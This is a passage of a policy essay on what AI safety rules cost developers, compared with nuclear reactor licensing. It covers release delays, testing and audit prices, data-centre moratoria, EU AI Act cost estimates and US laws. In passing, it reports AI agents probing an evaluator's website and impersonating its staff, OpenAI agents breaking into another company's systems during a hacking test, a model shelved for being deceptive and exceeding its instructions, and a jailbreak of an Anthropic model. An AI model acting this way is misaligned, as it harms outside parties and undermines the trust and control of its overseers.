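The calculation is correct only if the owner has already spent the $10 billion, as with a finished plant waiting for permission to operate. If the owner had not started building and had spent only $500 million on design and licensing, a year's delay would cost about $35 million, or $16 per kilowatt, which is one-twentieth as much.

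Interest matters much less for an AI model than for a reactor. If a developer spends $1 billion on training and then has to wait three months to release the model, interest at 7 percent comes to $17.5 million. The developer loses more by giving up some of its lead over rivals, and the size of that loss depends on how quickly they can offer the same capability at a lower price.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured this by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do so for 0.04 cents. Across the tests, the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year:

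price after t years = starting price × 13^(−t)

During a three-month delay (t = 0.25), the price falls to 53 percent of its starting level. It falls even faster for a capability that has just become available, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates from more than 21,000 advertised prices that the price of a given capability fell only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent. It finds no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

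| Estimate | Fall in a year | Fall in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 92% | 47% |
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached capability | 99% | 66% |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 79% | 32% |
| Zhu, advertised prices | 40% | 12% |

The two figures differ largely because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu included the full range of models on sale. Sellers often keep a model's price the same after a cheaper rival appears, so the lower figure may be closer to what a delayed developer would lose if many of its customers are slow to switch.

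Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $1 billion, after running costs, in the first three months after release. The developer will sell the model for a year, and earnings will fall in step with the price. If the price falls 47 percent every three months, the model would earn $1.96 billion over the year, or $1.04 billion if the developer releases it three months late while rivals keep to schedule. At Zhu's rate, the same delay would reduce earnings from $3.34 billion to $2.94 billion. The delay costs $920 million in the first case and $400 million in the second, both far more than the interest.

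These figures are probably too high for most real delays. The developer can keep selling its previous model and use the time to improve the new one, and its running costs may fall. Most importantly, no developer loses its lead if a rule delays them all equally, although users still wait three months for the newest models. The calculation fits best when a regulator delays only one company, or when foreign rivals don't have to follow the rule.

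The price data also have problems. Good test scores do not always translate into useful work, and Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the price decline may be a subsidy from investors. The calculation also leaves out any accidents that the delay prevents, and preventing accidents is presumably the reason for the rule.

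### Cheap tests and expensive failures

Developers can automate many safety tests and reuse them on the next model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates the cost of running tests from a shared collection at April 2025 prices. A set of hacking challenges cost $197 on GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most expensive models, and less than $3 on two cheaper models. A harder set of tasks for AI assistants cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1.

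A full outside audit costs more, but still very little compared with what the largest developers spend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that the most demanding kind would cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $4.5 million an hour. A $5 million audit would therefore cost about as much as an hour of this spending. Some of the money comes from investors rather than revenue, but a company of this size can clearly afford such an audit.

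The regulator's charges are a minor expense for reactors too. Pielke puts the fees for a combined licence at $50 million to $100 million. Quality-control rules cost much more. Pielke cites a 2010 estimate by NRC staff that these rules added 15 to 25 percent to construction costs, compared with rules based more closely on risk. At various points 40 to 80 percent of the components tested at Vogtle failed, and each failure led to more documentation and rework. Failing an AI test could likewise cost far more than running it.

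Reusing tests also has limits. Zhu found signs that models may have seen the questions from six of nine widely used tests during training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the models' ranking but did change the estimated gaps between them. A rule that requires a minimum score depends on those gaps. If the questions have leaked, a dangerous model could pass, and the regulator would have to pay for new tests.

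Testing more capable models may also require better security. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but did not get any private data. Evaluators may have to build more isolated test environments to prevent such incidents, which would offset some of the savings from automation. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that auditors may need more computing power as the consequences of missing a problem become more serious.

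### New models under old rules

AI developers can reuse code and many procedures, but unlike builders repeating a reactor design, they cannot assume that a new model is as safe as the last one. Even a model trained in the same way may be able to do things the old one could not, so developers have to redo some of the safety work for each generation.

Rules can also go out of date in a few years. For example, a rule might cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build a dangerous model with less than that, while cheaper chips may bring ordinary models from small companies under the rule. The regulator would have to keep changing the threshold to cover the same risk, and developers could find that a model they were already training had become subject to the rule.

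Retraining is the closest equivalent in AI to tearing out concrete. Suppose a regulator decides that models must not learn from certain research on dangerous viruses. Before training, a developer can remove those papers from the data fairly cheaply. After training, the developer may be able to block questions on the subject, but a determined user might get around the block. If the regulator insists on removing the knowledge completely, the developer may have to repeat the whole training run. For the $1 billion model in the earlier example, that would take perhaps another $1 billion and several more months.

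Applying new safety rules to existing systems is less of a problem for AI than it was for reactors, because AI models are replaced sooner. A utility expects to run a plant for decades, so exempting existing plants from a new rule would leave the risk in place for a long time. An AI regulator can often apply a new rule only to the next model, which may be less than a year away. Open models are harder to deal with because once people have downloaded one, its developer cannot take it back or force them to install a safer version. A regulator therefore has more reason to demand changes to an open model before its release.

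### Data centres

Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, are much more like reactors. They need land, permits, building crews and large amounts of electricity, and they can face strong local opposition. In July 2026 New York became the first state to block new large data centres, for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). A press release from the governor's office, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire), says the state will pause environmental permits while it writes new rules.

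Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reports that the moratorium halted $10 billion of development. If the owners had already spent all of that money, a year's delay at 7 percent interest would cost $700 million, the same as for the reactor. But companies still waiting for permits have probably spent only a small part of it.

Chips make the cost of delay less predictable. They are usually the most expensive part of a data centre, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 65 percent more of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, with twice the total computing power. The average chip was therefore about a fifth more powerful. After a delay, a company that has not yet ordered its chips can buy better ones, while chips already bought lose value in storage.

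Local opposition to data centers has spread quickly. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (LAist, 2026) counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that governments in California had passed or proposed since June. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Americans had voted on 47 local measures by 4 November and supported tighter controls in 46 of them.

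Some of these decisions have had little immediate effect. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November, although nobody had applied to build one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this as a new phase, in which governments restrict data centres before developers propose any. Other moratoria could interrupt projects already under way. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause until June 2027, and Greenwood reports that the pause covers expansions as well as new buildings. A company that had finished the first part of a site there might be unable to add the second.

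Restrictions on data centres have arrived during a building boom, unlike the early state moratoria on reactors, so they may prevent more construction. However, a data centre can serve distant customers, so a company can more easily choose another town or state. Companies would lose this advantage if most places adopted restrictions at once.

AI safety rules do not cause these costs. Residents object mainly to noise, water use and demand for electricity, and would do so even if every model were safe. Repealing a rule on model testing would therefore not get a data centre its permit. The two kinds of regulation can still interact, because a shortage of computing power would make testing or retraining a model more expensive.

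### Moving abroad

AI developers have more choice than utilities about which country's rules they work under. A utility cannot escape strict rules by building its reactor on another continent, because the electricity has to reach its customers. Copying a trained model to another country takes much less time than building a power plant. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that AI is digital and hard to detect.

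Training the largest models is much harder to move because it requires enormous data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. Comparing two sites does not show how much capacity is available outside the United States, but it suggests that a developer would have trouble replacing its American data centres quickly. The developer would also need electricity, staff and permission to export its chips.

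A developer can avoid a rule that applies only to training within a country by moving its training elsewhere. But if the rule applies to any model sold in the country, the developer has to comply or give up those customers. A government with a large market can therefore regulate foreign developers too, though it will find it harder to inspect their work.

Because AI developers can leave, they also have some bargaining power that American utilities lacked. A government that wants to keep an AI company has a reason to remove requirements that cost a lot and achieve little. It may also drop useful ones, especially if it can't easily tell whether the company intends to leave.

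## Estimates of what AI safety rules cost developers

The best-known estimate of what AI regulation will cost is €31 billion over five years. It dates from 2021, when the European Union's AI Act was only a proposal, and the researchers whose study it drew on called it grossly exaggerated. Governments have since passed laws aimed at frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models), but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much any of these developers spends as a result.

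### Two totals from one European study

The European Commission paid for the original study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked at CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and at two consultancies. They could not observe companies complying with a law that did not exist yet, so they estimated the total by adding up the costs of a list of tasks.

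One study estimated the cost of proposed requirements for an average AI system, which it assumed cost €170,000 to develop. For each requirement, such as keeping records or testing for accuracy, the study listed the activities involved and used standard tables from Germany's statistics office to estimate how long they would take. The activities came to 343 hours a year, or about €11,000 at €32 an hour. Adding a fifth of an extra employee's time (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and extra data (€500) brought the total to €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost.

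Companies would do some of this work without a law, since most test whether their products work. The researchers assumed that IT companies already did half of it and transport companies less than 6 percent, and that other sectors would gradually catch up. This lowered their estimate of the average cost to about €18,600 by 2025. To estimate the total cost, they used forecasts of the AI market and assumed that 10 percent of systems would be "high-risk", the category to which the main requirements apply.

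In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a much larger total. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies.

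The study's highest yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. They cover every AI system in the EU and assume that companies would do none of the required work without the rules. Other assumptions give very different totals.

| Systems covered | Work companies would do anyway | Market forecast | EU total, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Included | Higher | €31.3 billion |
| All | Excluded | Higher | €24.2 billion |
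| 10 percent | Excluded | Higher | €2.4 billion |
| 10 percent | Excluded | Lower | €1.0 billion |

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected to both of CDI's apparent assumptions. Coverage matters far more because it changes the total tenfold. CDI treated whole sectors, worth about 35 percent of the economy, as high-risk, but the proposal listed particular uses within them, such as software that decides who gets into a school. Even at 35 percent coverage, the €31 billion estimate would fall to about €11 billion. The predicted fall in investment also looks too big. If every system cost 17 percent more and companies kept their budgets fixed, spending on the systems themselves would fall by about 15 percent. For a larger fall, companies would also have to cut their budgets.

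Mueller's argument was stronger on quality management systems, the internal procedures and checks that a company needs before it can sell a high-risk AI system. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said most AI companies already had one, so counting it would be misleading. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) also note that the Commission left out some of the study's cost categories, and they criticize CDI for confusing the study with the Commission's own assessment.

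The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical equipment but doubtful for a small software company. Renda and colleagues noted that when the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, many software-only companies had to certify a quality system for the first time. A start-up whose only product cost €170,000 to develop could pay more for the quality system than for the product, while a company with 20 products would pay at most €16,500 per product to set one up. The Commission also rejected CDI's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000, Tech Monitor reported. CEPS thinks CDI probably got that figure by adding a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost. If so, it is a fair upper limit for a company starting from nothing, but it doesn't show what a typical company would pay.

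### Evidence since the AI Act began to apply

The act has applied in stages since February 2025, but the high-risk requirements, whose cost the study estimated, were not due to start until August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them. Companies therefore have at most a few months' experience of complying with them, and no official measurement of the cost seems to have replaced the 2021 forecast.

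Industry figures are hard to interpret. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives an estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. The association puts the cost of cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion. Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for the whole world in 2025 was also €3.3 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but if DIGITALEUROPE took its figure from that study, the figure is an old global forecast rather than a new European measurement.

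DIGITALEUROPE's members also report that their compliance costs have risen by 13 percent in six years. The figure covers all regulation, so it is weak evidence of what AI rules cost. If the members did not adjust for inflation, their real costs fell, because European prices rose by more than 13 percent over the period.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover what frontier developers spend on complying with safety laws. A useful one would compare spending before and after a law took effect, and separate out work the company had already planned.

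### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The legislature's cost estimates for the bill cover the state's spending but not the developers'. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the state's Department of Justice to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. At that stage, the bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030.

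By September 2025, legislators had removed the audits and assigned the Office of Emergency Services to receive incident reports. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) still repeated the earlier cost figures, so even the estimate of the state's own costs is for a different version of the bill from the one that passed.

The same analysis quotes the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, which called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If that is right, complying with SB 53 costs little, but the group wanted the bill to pass and so had a reason to play down its cost. Even when a law matches current practice, companies have to pay lawyers to check what they publish, and they lose the option of quietly dropping a safety practice when it becomes inconvenient.

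New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can have measured the cost of compliance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. It has been available since August 2025, but there seems to be no public figure for what a signatory spends.

The 2021 study cannot fill this gap because its method treats every €170,000 of spending as a separate system with its own paperwork. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would count as 5,000 systems and need about €146 million of compliance work. But a frontier developer writes one safety framework for all its models and one report for each new model, so its paperwork does not grow in proportion to its spending on computing.

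Some parts of the work do have published prices. As the previous section described, running a set of automated tests can cost from a few dollars to over a thousand, and *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimated the most demanding outside audit at several million dollars a year. Renda and colleagues estimated that certifying an ordinary AI system would cost €16,800 to €23,000, including the developer's own paperwork. They warned that the price could be much higher at first because very few organizations were qualified. Auditors of frontier models could be even scarcer, since many people with the right skills work for the developers.

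An auditor's fee also leaves out what the developer spends on hosting the audit. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside research groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and a procedure for settling disputes. Engineers have to build the environment and answer the assessors' questions, and their time could easily cost more than the assessors do.

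### The same bill for two developers

SB 53 puts its heaviest requirements on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A hypothetical developer just over that threshold employs ten compliance staff at $400,000 each, including overheads. That is two more people than California's Department of Justice planned to hire, and their pay is higher because AI companies compete for the same staff. The developer also pays $5 million for a yearly audit, which SB 53 does not require but a stricter law might. A second hypothetical developer has the same compliance costs but $30 billion in revenue.

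| Yearly compliance bill | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $30 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only: $4 million | 0.8% | 0.013% |
| Staff and audit: $9 million | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Staff and audit after ten years of 24% growth: $77 million | 15.5% | 0.26% |

The smaller developer pays 60 times as large a share of its revenue. The larger company would probably need more staff because it has more models to test, but even if its bill were five times as high, at $45 million, it would pay only 0.15 percent of its revenue. A revenue threshold therefore protects small companies well, but a company whose revenue rises one dollar above it can suddenly owe several million.

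The last row uses Mooz's estimate of how fast American reactor costs rose and holds revenue constant. A company whose revenue also grew by 24 percent a year would still be paying 1.8 percent of its revenue after ten years. The row shows why low compliance costs in the first year do not rule out a regulatory ratchet, but it is not a forecast. Detecting a ratchet would require measuring these costs the same way every year, and nobody has yet published a first measurement.

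The larger developer earns $9 million in less than three hours, but by the earlier calculation, a three-month delay to one successful model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Any estimate of what safety rules cost will therefore depend mostly on which delays it includes.

### Delays that companies impose on themselves

OpenAI delayed its work several times in 2026. In August it told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slowdown both to Astra's abilities and to a security incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems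 while taking a hacking test.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the durations. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release. There are no published figures for what any of this cost. The pause may have cost less than it seems to, because a developer can often use idle chips for something else.

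At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was too deceptive by the company's standards and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

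These delays are a cost of safety work, but most of them are not a compliance cost, because OpenAI acted on its own standards. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, including those of the AI Act, and its Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. Repealing the AI Act or SB 53 would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra less deceptive, so critics of regulation cannot fairly count its cancellation as a cost of those laws. Part of the delay may not be a safety cost in the usual sense, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them, and fixing this fault before release also improves the product.

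When a law and a company's own tests both hold up a model, only the extra time should count:

compliance delay = release date with the law − release date without the law

Suppose a developer's own tests take 60 days. If a regulator reviews the model at the same time and finishes in 45 days, the review adds no delay. A 75-day review would add 15 days. If the regulator starts only after the developer has finished, a 45-day review adds all 45 days.

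However, the release date without the law is a guess, and the law can affect what a company does voluntarily. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, so a voluntary promise can become a legal requirement. A company may also delay a model partly to persuade legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary. If competition later pushed developers to lower their standards, a law that now adds no delay could start to cause delays.

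Measuring delay from a planned release date, such as October for GPT-6.1 Astra, has the same weakness as Ehrlich's reactor figures, which started from the owners' schedules. A developer that expects six weeks of legal checks will include them in its planned date, so an observer would see no delay even though the law caused one.

Some safeguards also burden users in ways that don't appear in a developer's accounts. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Whether that burden counts as a compliance cost again depends on whether a law required the checks.

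### Why estimates go wrong

In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson studied cost forecasts made before American environmental and workplace rules took effect. They compared the forecasts with later results and found that estimates of total cost had been too high more often than too low. Companies often find a cheaper way to comply once they have to. But some of the rules that cost less than forecast also achieved less than officials had expected.

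Renda and colleagues assumed that companies would become better prepared every year and that the rules would stay the same. Their falling cost per system follows from those assumptions, so it is not evidence against a regulatory ratchet. Engineers can learn to meet a fixed rule more cheaply, but a forecast cannot account for requirements that nobody has written yet. American reactors cost far more than first estimated, which suggests that the cost per AI system might not fall if regulators keep adding requirements.

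The study's estimate could also be too low for the first year. It leaves out most legal and consultancy fees, which can be large when a law is new and its wording unclear. Experts at one of the study's workshops said that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the wage for the estimated 343 hours of work would raise the cost per system from €29,277 to about €40,000, which is 24 percent of the development cost.

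Self-interest affects the estimates in both directions. Trade associations want lighter rules, so they have a reason to report high costs and to include work that their members would do anyway. The Commission and the sponsors of SB 53 had a reason to prefer low estimates for their own proposals. Developers can also gain from describing their own delays, which make them look responsible. These motives do not make the figures false, but a total with no published method is weak evidence, whoever produced it. CEPS, to its credit, published its assumptions in enough detail for others to check its calculations.

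Every figure so far also leaves out projects that were never started because of the rules. A survey cannot reach a founder who read the rules and chose another business. The CDI report, in ITIF's version, says that its total excludes deterred investment in European start-ups. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the CEPS study for the same omission. The CEPS study also left out higher prices for consumers and any gain in public trust. Greater trust could offset some of the loss, because customers may buy more AI products if they believe the products are safe.

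Researchers could look for lost AI projects by comparing how many companies enter the market in places with and without a rule, or by counting how often developers release a model in Europe months after releasing it elsewhere. Either result would be hard to attribute to safety rules alone, because developers also hold back products over privacy and competition law, and start-ups also choose locations for their investors and staff.

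## How AI safety rules have changed since 2021

Without cost data, the best way to look for a ratchet in AI regulation is to check whether governments have added requirements faster than they have removed them. The table lists the main changes up to early December 2026, including voluntary promises but not pending bills.

| Date | Change | Effect on requirements | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | None yet | Concern about particular uses of AI |
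| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Added | ChatGPT and warnings about later models |
| August 2024 | AI Act comes into force | Added | The 2021 proposal, widened after ChatGPT |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | None | Industry opposition and doubts about its scope |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Removed | Change of president |
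| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI rules | None | Opposition from states and both parties |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Added | Search for a milder replacement for SB 1047 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, with amendments to follow | Added | Legislators' safety concerns, softened to match California |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause unilaterally | Removed (voluntary) | Competition |
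| June 2026 | US export controls take two Anthropic models offline | Added, then lifted after 18 days | Report of a way around one model's safeguards |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Added | Not clear, though it builds on other states' laws |
| July 2026 | EU's Digital Omnibus amends the AI Act | Mostly postponed or narrowed, with one new ban | Competitiveness and unfinished technical standards |
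| August 2026 | Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models | Enforcement added | Date set in 2024 |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House safety accord | Added (voluntary) | Concern about stronger models |

### The European Union

The EU's 2021 proposal covered uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and set no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while European legislators were still negotiating. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the EU then hurried to cover general-purpose models. The final act requires developers of these models to document how they built them, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties took effect in August 2025.

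The first amendments to the act mostly loosened it. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive, according to its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Commission has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. Parliament approved the AI package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply, so no company has yet had to meet the requirements behind the €31 billion cost estimate.

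Those requirements will now start in December 2027 for systems sold on their own and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists permanent changes. An AI feature in a product no longer counts as a safety component if its failure could not endanger anyone, and AI in machinery has to satisfy only the machinery rules. The package also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

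The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready when legislators postponed the requirements. A company that built its procedures without the standards might have had to rebuild those procedures later, much as reactor builders redid work they had begun before the design was complete. The postponement looks like erosion because legislators made no finding that high-risk systems were safer than expected, but it may have spared companies that rework. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend partly on when the standards were finished. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the final version has fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for.

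The Omnibus loosened the EU's rules for ordinary uses of AI, but it kept the duties on general-purpose models and strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them. That same week, on 2 August, the Commission also gained the power to fine these models' developers, which tightened the EU's control over the largest of them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to have an outside audit every year, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky.

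The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability. Newsom signed one of these, SB 53, a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops the ban and limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. It still gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

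Illinois then added the audits that California had removed from SB 53 ten months earlier. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, favors starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

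In California and New York, legislators weakened their bills before they became law. Across the states, however, requirements have grown, because a developer working in all three has to meet the strictest rule on each subject:

effective requirement = strictest of (California, New York, Illinois)

A new state law can tighten this requirement but not loosen it. Repealing a law loosens the requirement only if that law was the strictest. If California abolished its 15-day deadline, for example, developers would still have to report most serious incidents to New York within 72 hours. Separate state laws can therefore ratchet up the requirement even if no state tightens its existing rules.

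### Attempts to override state laws

A federal law could stop this by overriding the states. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years without setting federal safety rules in its place. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that a Senate committee had tied the ban to federal broadband money. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws, but the three frontier laws are still on the books.

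In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call, it would place federal duties on large developers and override state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought the override would make it harmful overall.

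Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. This version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators again considered overriding state laws in September, this time along with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. By December, none of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws.

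In 18 months, the main federal proposals went from removing state rules without replacing them to adding federal rules while keeping the state ones. Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register. It asked officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

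Ten days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that to comply, it had to switch off both models for every customer. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two weeks of work with Anthropic, but Sexton notes that officials never explained what had made the model safe.

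This was a mid-project change, and it came even later than most nuclear back-fits, after hundreds of millions of people already had access to the product. It may have done little to reduce risk. Anthropic said that the jailbreak exposed only minor, known software flaws and that other public models could find the same ones. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government has published no evidence contradicting the claim. Eighteen days is short compared with the 17-month halt in reactor licensing around the Calvert Cliffs ruling, but four members of Congress from both parties worried about the precedent and asked for the criteria and legal authority behind the decision, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

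The next big release suggests they had reason to worry. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a wide launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such steps amount to licensing that Congress never authorized. The center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes the president, but Sexton also says the government in effect holds a standing veto over new models.

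Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot count its requirements or tell whether they are growing. A future president could also loosen or tighten them without asking Congress.

### The bills closest to nuclear licensing

Three federal bills would give the government legal powers over frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

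Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a reactor's operating licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, though independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, somewhat like the resident inspectors the NRC keeps at power plants. They would test a model before the company used it internally and before the company released it to the public, and the model would have to meet federal safety standards. A developer could therefore face two checks on the same model, as utilities did with construction permits and operating licences. If the standards changed between the checks, the developer might have to redo expensive work.

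The same bill would let the regulator limit how quickly a model's capabilities, or the inputs to its development, grow. Similarly, the AEC capped the size of new reactors in 1973 to stop designs from growing faster than the industry's experience. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

The FRONTIER Act is lighter, and its revised form sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, independent verification organizations had 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before a release whether the model was safe enough. This is a gap, but it also means developers would not have to wait for permission.

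None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, has a Republican sponsor. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), and Congress did not pass that either. Some newer proposals are stricter. One bill would impose a permanent ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and a California package from 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). Politicians can easily introduce bills, however, so the growing number of them is better evidence of public concern than of a ratchet.

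### Promises that companies made and dropped

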